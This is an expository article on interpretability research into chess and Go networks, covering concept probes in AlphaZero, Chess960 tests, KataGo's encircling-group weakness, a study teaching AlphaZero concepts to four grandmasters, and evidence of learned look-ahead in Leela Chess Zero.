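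The researchers probed for nine such patterns. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. Probes did better on the normal boards. The researchers then set up positions where the program would win if it used a pattern correctly and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the program could win with all the patterns that help connect stones.

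The trained program did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. People learn not to waste moves on these cells, but the program still played in them in about a quarter of the tests. The concept was also harder to detect with probes. The program may not have learned it well because a wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already decided. A concept that people find useful may therefore be of little use even to a very strong program.

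During training, the program began to pass the tests before probes could detect the concepts. The search apparently found the patterns first, and the network learned them by imitating the search. But Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program misused a pattern on the same boards where its network failed to represent it, so the evidence linking representation to use is still indirect.

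### How much a good fit leaves unexplained

A sceptic can accept these measurements and find them unsurprising. People have studied chess for centuries, and strong players often choose the same moves as AlphaZero, so at least some of their concepts are likely to have counterparts in its network. Human descriptions can also fit a player that has no concepts at all. A commentator can often say correctly that a tablebase move exposes the king or pins a knight, but the computer chose the move only because it leads to the fastest win.

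The fits are also far from perfect. If Stockfish's total score had a standard deviation of two pawns across the test positions, for example, an $r^2$ of 0.75 would leave a typical error of $2\sqrt{0.25}$, or one pawn, which can decide a game between masters.

Even a perfect probe would show only that AlphaZero's activations contain what Stockfish's formula measures, and they might contain much more. To find out how much of a network's evaluation human concepts can explain, researchers have to predict the evaluation from those concepts. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) did this for Stockfish's network in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. A weighted sum of the older Stockfish's hand-written concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

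King safety accounted for much less of the network's evaluation than of Stockfish's hand-written one, yet the network evaluated attacks more accurately. The researchers examined positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly better, and found that the hand-written rules often exaggerated the danger from a queen or rook that could attack the king immediately. The network had apparently learned a better version of king safety than the one programmers wrote. A grandmaster might recognise it as king safety even though a probe for Stockfish's formula scored poorly. The unexplained part of the network's evaluation may therefore include both familiar ideas that people have defined badly and new ones.

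### From standard chess to Chess960

If a network has learned a general concept, a probe for it should still work in unusual positions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested this with Chess960, a form of chess that randomises the starting order of the back-row pieces. Memorised openings are useless there, but advice such as "control the centre" still applies. They studied Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-weight transformer, which was trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations and plays much worse at Chess960 than at standard chess.

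The standard positions came from an existing set that experts had labelled by strategic theme. For Chess960, the researchers had strong players pick and label 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on standard positions, and the table gives the accuracy of the best kind.

| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
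| Advance of the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The probes' accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points but stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not understand the concepts. The drop could also come from the probes themselves. A probe trained on standard positions may learn where knights usually stand when they have an outpost, and that clue fails in Chess960, where the pieces start on different squares. Probes trained only on Chess960 did no better on most concepts, but they had few examples to learn from. The results show that the probes' accuracy depends partly on familiar positions, but not whether the network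 or the probe is responsible.

Accuracy differed more between layers. In layers 2 to 5 of the network's 18, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%. Probes trained on standard chess to detect pawn play in the centre fell from 75% accuracy in layer 2 to below 50% in layer 15 when applied to Chess960 positions. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as increasingly alien. The decline resembles the fading of some concepts in AlphaZero, but it may have a simpler explanation. The network's final output is an evaluation of a single move, so a general description of the board is of little use in its last layers. The high scores in early layers may also come partly from the input, which the researchers did not probe for comparison.

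### Encircling groups in Go

A failure of the Go program KataGo shows that a network's judgments can match a human concept in ordinary positions but not in others. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does and is far stronger than any human. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it, so players must constantly judge which groups are safe. To be so strong, KataGo must judge this extremely well in normal games.

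The Go program KataGo can go badly wrong when a group forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat it. Against this program, KataGo builds a lead that looks decisive, then loses a large encircling group that a human could easily have saved. An expert Go player on the research team judged that people would see the danger and avoid it. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to tell whether these groups are safe, and noted that the groups are normally very rare.

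More training and more search have not solved the problem. KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new opponent still won 65% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. Another opponent beat a later version in 56% of games, even when that version ran 65,536 simulations per move.

These experiments studied KataGo's play, not its activations, so they don't show what it represents in place of the human concept. But an ordinary probing study could easily have missed the problem. Suppose encircling groups occur in one position in 10,000 (an invented figure). A test set of 30,000 positions, the size McGrath and colleagues used, would contain about three of them. A probe for group safety could get all three wrong and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Finding similar gaps in AlphaZero's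 chess concepts would require positions chosen to separate the human concept from whatever usually accompanies it, and a random sample of human games contains few of those.

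## Finding new concepts in AlphaZero and teaching them to four grandmasters

A linear probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues wanted to find concepts that people don't have, so they used AlphaZero's own search in place of human labels. When the search chooses one line of play over another, the positions in the chosen line presumably have more of some quality that accounts for the choice. The researchers looked for such qualities in the network's activations and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023 preprint, revised for publication in 2025) describes the work. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), adds technical details and some criticism of the study.

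### From a disagreement to a vector

The researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. They took two versions of the network from the last stages of training, 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger version an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one. They kept the 3,974 positions where the two policies favored different moves and the choice mattered according to the stronger version's evaluation, and they searched for a concept in each one. Both versions were already stronger than any human, so whatever the better one had learned in between is unlikely to be in chess books. It may not be a concept either, since many tiny corrections could add up to 75 points.

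AlphaZero ran its search on every position. The chosen line was the sequence of moves and replies that the search rated best. A rejected line was another path through the same tree that the search either valued at least 0.2 lower (on a scale from −1 to +1) or visited at least 10% less. Without such a gap, AlphaZero might have picked between the lines arbitrarily. The researchers followed the lines for five or ten positions. They also used rejected lines that branched off the chosen line after one or more moves, because each extra comparison rules out some vectors that fit by accident.

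Let $z_t^+$ be a layer's activations at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ its activations at the same step of the rejected line that starts at move $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^+\ \ge\ v^{\top}z_{t,j}^-\quad\text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

The constraints require that, at every step, the chosen line score at least as high on the concept as each rejected line. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, sets most of those numbers to zero, as in McGrath and colleagues' probes. For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

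As printed, this problem has a useless solution. If every number in $v$ is zero, both sides of each inequality are zero, so all the constraints hold, and no other vector has a smaller sum. The preprint and the thesis print the same constraint and state no margin that would exclude this solution. The researchers can't have used zero vectors, because a zero vector would satisfy the constraints in any new position, and the vectors they fitted to Stockfish's concepts did so only about three-quarters of the time. They presumably used the standard fix of requiring the chosen line to score higher by some positive margin $m$. The size of $m$ doesn't affect which direction the method finds, because doubling $m$ just doubles every number in the best $v$.

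In an invented example, a layer has two activations, the lines are two positions long, and $m$ is 1. Compared with the other line, the chosen line has a first activation that is higher by 2 at the first position and by 4 at the second. Its second activation is higher by 1 and then lower by 1. The vector (0.5, 0) gives the chosen line a lead of 1 and then 2, so the lead is always at least $m$. The vector (0.4, 0.2) also works, but its numbers add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5. The best vector gives the second activation a weight of zero.

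A real layer has up to 16,384 activations, and a single position gives at most a few dozen constraints, so some vector will almost always satisfy them, even if the two lines don't differ by anything a chess player would call an idea. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent familiar concepts or to apply to only one position, and they designed two filters to remove these. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) later extended their approach to Leela, using sparse features.

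### Checking the method on familiar concepts

The researchers first tried the method on concepts people already have. They fitted vectors for piece types, Stockfish's hand-written concepts, openings, and the themes of the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles with 100 positions per theme. They then checked how often the constraints held in positions they had not used for fitting. At layer 19, the last one before the network divides into policy and value, the constraints held 99% of the time for pieces, 92% for the strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. For a random vector, they would hold about 50% of the time. For pieces, ten examples were often enough to get close to the full accuracy.

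Like a successful probe, this shows only that the network carries the information. To find out whether the network uses it, the researchers strengthened a theme's vector in the activations and watched the policy's choice of move. They replaced the activations $z$ with

$$\tilde z=(1-\alpha)\,z+\alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the change. Schut reports that this could make the policy solve more of the puzzles on that theme. The vectors that had done best in the earlier check helped the most.

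The concept vector makes up very little of this change. The best value of $\beta$ was 0.01. If $z$ has a length of 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the formula shrinks $z$ to a length of 90 and adds a vector of length 0.1. Shrinking the activations could alter the policy's top move on its own. But the shrinkage is the same for accurate and inaccurate vectors, so it can't explain why the accurate ones helped more. In trials on two themes, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 2 lowered the success rate of a change in the policy's own layers from 59% to 40%.

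The researchers tested the method on human themes, which come with puzzles and accepted solutions. The results are reasonable evidence that the method can find directions that affect AlphaZero's moves, but they don't show that AlphaZero uses the new vectors. The researchers found those by comparing lines of play, not by changing the network's activity.

### Teaching a weaker network

The researchers first filtered the concepts by testing whether a weaker network could learn from each one. They searched AlphaZero's games for examples of each concept, which were positions where its vector again separated the chosen line from a rejected one. For the weaker network, they used the most advanced copy saved during AlphaZero's training whose top move matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained this copy to imitate the finished network's policy on some of the examples,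 then tested how often the two networks' top moves matched on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Schut and colleagues tested a pupil taken from 16,000 steps into training. After 50 passes through a concept's examples, it agreed with the finished network on new examples about as often as a copy that had trained by self-play for between 10,000 and 250,000 steps. Another pupil, which practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. The concepts that passed therefore apply to more than one position, and practising on some examples helps with others.

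The pupil that studied a concept's examples also improved at random positions, and by more than the pupil that had practised on random positions. The examples apparently taught it some general chess along with the concept. It still had plenty of general chess to learn. Kramnik thought that a copy of AlphaZero from this stage of training had only a crude grasp of material, so a lesson that helps such a player might be obvious to a grandmaster.

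### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The researchers also needed evidence that the concepts were new to people. They took 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, passed them through the network, and computed the rank of the activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies. For example, if one activation is always twice another, the pair contributes one direction instead of two.

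| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (end of the shared network) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, or rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and they looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23, where AlphaZero's rank exceeded the human rank by the most. They thought it unlikely that AlphaZero's positions were simply more varied, because their rank at the input was slightly lower than that of the human positions.

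However, the input rank is a poor measure of variety. There are 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, and pawns can't stand on the first or last row, which leaves 736 combinations of piece and square. Ranks of 730 and 728 suggest that both samples contained nearly all of these. Almost any large collection of games would, even if the positions varied little in other ways. AlphaZero's games could still combine the pieces in more varied ways and so produce more varied activations.

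The activations for human games also come from AlphaZero's network, so a plan that the network detects counts towards the human total even if neither grandmaster noticed it. A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean better chess either. Beginners reach strange positions, so their games might have a higher rank than grandmasters' games even though beginners know less. Comparing the two would be an easy control. The difference at layer 19 shows that AlphaZero's games make its network respond in somewhat more varied ways, and superhuman knowledge is only one possible reason.

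The second filter applied the same idea to individual concepts. The researchers found the main directions $u_i^h$ in the activations from human games and $u_i^a$ in those from AlphaZero's games. They then measured how well the first $k$ directions of each kind could rebuild a concept vector:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{b}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}b_i u_i^h\Bigr\rVert^2-\min_{c}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i u_i^a\Bigr\rVert^2$$

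A positive score means AlphaZero's directions fit the vector better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original vectors, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

Any advantage counted, however small. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave AlphaZero's directions an advantage even for familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues preferred a numerical measure because judging novelty from a description is subjective. Any description has to use existing words, which make a new idea sound like an old one. But a position can be typical of AlphaZero's games without involving any idea that would surprise a grandmaster.

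### Lessons without descriptions

Three of the four grandmasters were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's play well from his work with McGrath and colleagues. The researchers kept the individual results anonymous.

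Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each test. They worked at home, in their own time. In the first test, they had two hours to choose a move for each position and write down their thoughts. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same positions. Finally, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last test at random. They gave different concepts to different players so that they could try 13 in all.

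The researchers did not describe the concepts to the grandmasters or label the puzzles by concept. Chess trainers often set pupils a group of puzzles on one theme, and the researchers hoped that players this strong could generalise from examples in the same way. Leaving the concepts unexplained avoided having to describe ideas for which there may be no words, but it also made the task harder than an ordinary lesson, in which the trainer would usually name the theme, such as sacrifices on h7.

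The puzzles were difficult. The researchers used only positions where AlphaZero's evaluation agreed with the results of further self-play and where the version 75 points weaker, which was still superhuman, chose a different move. They also removed positions with well-known solutions.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle from the first test, the grandmaster, playing White, chose 9.Be3, which develops the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster put it. White loses no time, because it is Black's turn in both cases. The only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

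In one line that AlphaZero considered, White gives up its queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which is seven points for nine by the usual count. Black castles, White exchanges knights on d4, and the white queen takes a pawn there (10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4). Black's other knight then moves to g4, uncovering an attack by the bishop on g7 against the queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, and each side's bishop then captures on d4 (13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4). White continues to develop its pieces, without winning the queen back or forcing checkmate.

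Schut and colleagues report that White stands better with the black pawn on h6 and is lost with it on h7. This may be partly because White's capture on g4 has opened the h-file for a rook. Black's bishop no longer guards a pawn on h6, while the king would guard one on h7. White's bishop on d4 also points at the black king.

Black can avoid the sacrifice. In AlphaZero's main line, Black exchanges a pair of knights before playing the pawn to h6, and White ends up slightly better with the queens still on the board. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" and pointed out that Black's planned advance of the f-pawn is less effective with the pawn on h6. Strong players already know that a bishop move can provoke a weakness, but the researchers think that using one to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice may be new.

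The second puzzle for the same concept looks different. White's king stands on b1, and the grandmaster wanted to advance the g-pawn. AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that stops a black knight from reaching e4. In one continuation, it later pushes the b-pawn from in front of its own king and lets Black take it. White's rooks then switch from the kingside to attack the black king on the queenside. The grandmaster understood the queen move after seeing AlphaZero's line, but described the push of the b-pawn as "not natural".

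This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first test and two of four in the last. One of the two correct answers was 24.Bb3, which can force a black rook to defend a pawn passively before White starts to play on the other wing. The other was 22...Bc6, which improves Black's bishop and discourages White from advancing the f-pawn, because the exchanges that follow would leave White with weak pawns.

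The researchers could not say exactly what these four positions have in common. They suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving a piece while hindering the opponent's plans. Much good grandmaster play would fit this description. They acknowledge that their description may not capture the concept fully and that the connection between the examples isn't obvious.

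They also tried to relate each new concept to familiar ones by calculating which concepts tend to appear in the same positions. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English translation, through related words such as "fun" and "warmth". This concept's strongest links were to space and to recapturing pieces. But the method found 29% of all possible links, so a typical link isn't very informative. In a check on two concepts, a network that learned one of them improved more on five linked concepts than on five unlinked ones. The links therefore give some indication of which concepts help a network learn others, but a player couldn't reconstruct a concept from them.

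Grandmasters failed to learn some of the other concepts. The preprint by Schut and colleagues gives an example involving one grandmaster, in which AlphaZero's moves included 33.g4 and 18.a4. Both are pawn advances away from the centre, which grandmasters consider all the time, so the difficulty must have been in recognising when such an advance is right.

### The scores

All four grandmasters did better in the last test than in the first.

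| Grandmaster | First test | Last test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would result from 7 out of 16. The grandmasters' scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

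Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The gain would then be seven standard errors above zero, and chance could be ruled out for all practical purposes. But the counts don't allow such a small standard error. The changes for the 13 concepts have to add up to 11 puzzles. With eight increases and two decreases, the most even pattern possible is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so the standard error is

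$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{13}}\sqrt{\frac{25-11^2/13}{12}}\approx 0.32$$

Any other pattern would make it larger. Squaring a standard error of 0.35 gives about 0.12, so the published figure might be missing a square root, but this is only a guess.

The average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero, with a standard error of 0.32. If the grandmasters had learned nothing, a result at least that far from zero would occur about one time in 50. A cruder test, which counts only how many concepts had scores that rose or fell, puts the chance at about one in nine. Both calculations treat the concepts as independent, although each player contributed three or four of them. Nearly half of the extra correct answers came from grandmaster 1, whose score started at zero and so could not fall. The other three players' combined score rose from 33% to 49%, and chance would produce a difference of that size about one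 time in seven.

The results for single concepts are even weaker. Suppose a grandmaster could already solve two of the eight puzzles for a concept and learned nothing from AlphaZero's lines. Random assignment would put both puzzles in the last test 21% of the time, and the score would rise from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. The score for the concept with the queen sacrifice rose by exactly this much. Across 13 concepts, a few such improvements are likely by luck.

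### Learning a concept or learning what to expect

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from learning the concepts. After an hour with AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster would have noticed that the natural move was usually wrong and that the right one was often quiet or strange. Looking harder for strange moves would raise the score on any concept, including ones the player had never studied. Practice with the test format might also help.

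A control group could have separated these effects. The researchers trained some of the pupil networks on random positions as a control, but they had no equivalent for the grandmasters. Schut acknowledges that the study didn't test players on a concept they hadn't been taught. She replies that top players already work with engines all the time, and that learning to look for an engine's kind of move would itself be useful. The 2025 paper argues that players this experienced already look for moves that aren't obvious, so a hint that such moves exist should affect them less than it would weaker players.

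These replies have some force, but 25% correct in the first test shows that the grandmasters' usual search for surprising moves often failed on these puzzles, so it could have improved once they knew what kind of answer to expect. The pupil networks also played better in random positions after their lessons, which suggests that the grandmasters' improvement could be general too. A general improvement would help a chess player, but it would be weak evidence that a particular vector stands for a concept that grandmasters can learn.

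A better experiment would teach each player one set of concepts and test them on both that set and another they hadn't been taught, but it would have to be much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that general practice raises the success rate to 35% and learning the right concept raises it to 47%. An experiment would need about 260 puzzles on taught concepts and 260 on untaught ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At ten minutes per puzzle, some of the best players in the world would have to work for a total of nearly 90 hours. The researchers deliberately spread their players' limited time over many concepts because they could not tell in advance which ones people could learn. Schut and colleagues call their work a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept.

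Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, although many chess positions have more than one good move. If a grandmaster picked AlphaZero's move for the wrong reasons, the answer counted as wrong. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but someone has to judge the reasoning, and a few doubtful cases could matter when the total gain is 11 puzzles. In the last test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which Schut calls overthinking. These answers scored nothing, so the scores may understate how many of the ideas had become familiar.

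The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, and the grandmasters didn't play games to test whether the lessons made them stronger. A player could learn to choose 9.Bg5 and then miss the queen sacrifice that may be needed four moves later.

### Why people missed AlphaZero's moves

Schut and colleagues suggest two reasons for the differences between human and machine play. First, people learn to expect certain concepts to matter in certain kinds of position, which limits the plans they consider. AlphaZero learned its own priorities, giving less importance to material and switching more readily from one side of the board to the other. Second, AlphaZero was trained to find the best move, while people play to beat an opponent who may be tired, short of time or weak in certain positions.

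In another of the puzzles, White has a queen and rooks near a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and starts to regroup on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A player who has learned to expect an attack whenever the enemy king is weak might not even consider it.

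The Lichess article on the study offers a simpler explanation. Its author doubts that much learning took place and thinks that people often know a concept and see that it applies but miss an important move when calculating. Weighing several ideas can also be harder than finding them. The puzzle with 9.Bg5 supports this view. Grandmasters know how to provoke a weak pawn, but to learn how much the pawn on h6 matters, they would have to look past the loss of their queen and judge the resulting position correctly. Their comments in the last test also support it, since they often considered AlphaZero's move and still decided against it.

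## Calculation of future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

If grandmasters missed AlphaZero's moves because they miscalculated where a line would lead, learning another concept would not have helped them much. AlphaZero does most of its calculation by searching, but its network might also do some each time it evaluates a position. A network could learn facts, such as that a knight sacrifice near the king often works when a rook can join the attack. It could also learn a procedure that works out a later move in any position and uses it to choose the current one. Researchers looked for such a procedure in Leela, whose networks anyone can inspect.

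### One token per square

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights, using only its policy, without search. The network was trained to imitate searches run by an earlier version of Leela, and some ability to calculate future moves would have helped it do so.

Leela Chess Zero is a transformer. Transformer language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keep a list of numbers for each one. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and each has 768 numbers at every layer. Information passes between squares through components called attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that controls how much information passes from one square to the other. The network has 360 heads, each of which computes 4,096 weights,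 for a total of about 1.5 million weights for every position.

The network scores a move using only the final numbers on the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it similarly stores information about later moves on the squares where those moves will happen.

### Choosing puzzles that require calculation

The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the third move in a line is the player's second. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. To remove easy puzzles, they dropped those where a tiny network with 390,000 weights gave more than 10% probability to any move the player had to find. They also dropped puzzles where Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because it may not have worked out the solution. Finally, they kept only puzzles where the tiny network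 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in 40 of the original puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player's piece has just reached, usually because the player has sacrificed that piece. The same was true of 47% of the original puzzles.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. A network that relied only on facts about the current board might choose the knight move because it resembles sacrifices that have worked before. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about the rook move, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that information.

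### Swapping activations between two positions

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but hardly affected the tiny network's, so that only a stronger player would notice the difference. They then ran Leela on the original position but, at one layer, replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered position. If Leela's probability for the winning move fell, that square must have held information the network needed.

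They measured the fall in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a move with probability $p$. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, replacing the numbers for h6, the altered square, had the largest effect in early layers. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, where the rook will give mate, and in late layers it came from g6, where the knight lands. The knight's move doesn't touch h4, so that square's importance is hard to explain unless the network takes the rook move into account.

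The same pattern held on average. At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers excluded that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, then took the largest effect from any remaining square in each puzzle. Those effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

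The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, and the researchers don't know why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Another possible reason is that removing the best reply wouldn't make the player's first move any worse.

### Cutting a single link

Information about the third move has to reach the first move's destination square before it can affect the choice of first move. When the researchers replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, one head in layer 12 had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's.

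Jenner and colleagues then set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network apparently depends on this one weight in a substantial minority of the puzzles.

Other heads seem to calculate what a piece will do after it has moved. The researchers found 22 heads whose largest weights connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they took the heads for the type of piece that made the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from that move's destination. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from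 a random square, had little effect.

### Reading the third move

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's destination. Let $h_t$ be the numbers on the first move's destination and $h_y$ those on another square $y$. The probe gives each square the score

$$(U h_y)\cdot(V h_t)$$

and predicts the square with the highest score. $U$ and $V$ are tables of weights that the probe learns, and each reduces 768 numbers to 32. An attention head computes its weights in much the same way. The probe was right 92% of the time at layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

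The probe shows that the information is readable, and the patching and cutting experiments show that the network uses it. But all the effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, cutting the special link in layer 12 had a smaller effect than cutting all the head's other links. The mechanism may therefore be partly specialised for sacrifices. The researchers also did not work out the full sequence of steps the network uses to look ahead.

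### How far ahead, and how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network with longer puzzles, including 2,200 with seven moves. Probes could still find the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth), but they were less accurate for moves further ahead. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

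He also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. It responds to this pattern wherever it occurs in the line. For instance, if the opponent captures on the square of the third move, the head carries information back from the square of the fifth. This is some of the best evidence that the network follows a procedure, because it applies the same mechanism at different depths rather than a separate rule for each. But the mechanism isn't fully general, since the head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't.

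To see whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. When he replaced the numbers on the square of the third move in one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely, as expected if the network compares the two lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which breaks down more of the network's computation, also finds that the network works on moves in parallel.

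Cruz says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The network could have learned a template for "sacrifice, recapture, mate" that fits many combinations of squares, and using it would look much like calculating. He suggests testing the network on unfamiliar kinds of position or on chess with slightly different rules, where a general procedure would be more likely to work than a memorised pattern.

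### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues asked what Leela would play if its computation stopped partway through the network. They took the numbers at a given layer, left out what later layers would have added, and passed the result to the part of the network that chooses moves. This gave them a policy for the input and for each of the 15 layers, numbered from 0. They played these policies against each other.

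| Where they read the move | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 3 | 832 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

The last three layers account for 60% of the total gain, while the six layers from 6 to 11 add only 124 points. But the middle layers may contribute more than these ratings measure. Training never required them to produce a move, and they may hold useful information in a form that the policy output can't use. The look-ahead results show, for example, that until layer 12 much of the information about the third move is on that move's own square, where it can't affect the score of the first move. The rapid improvement begins at the layer where the special head transfers this information.

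Sandmann and colleagues also compared how the layers ranked the legal moves in 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. The early layers' rankings tended to run opposite to the final layer's, and agreement stayed low until about layer 12. In the language model GPT-2, by contrast, the ranking of possible next words gets steadily closer to the final ranking with each layer.

### A winning move that the last layers drop

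In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The full network moves the queen back to c8 instead, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind by Stockfish's evaluation. The table gives the probability of each move at different layers.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 | Three other queen captures | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
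| 0 | 45.7% | 52.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 43.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 29.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 16.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 14 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The winning move already has the highest probability at layer 0, but the network probably hasn't calculated anything by then. It gives 98% of the probability to the four queen captures, three of which lose badly, so it seems to be doing little more than favouring captures. By layer 12 it clearly distinguishes the winning capture from the other three, but two layers later it gives the winning move almost no probability.

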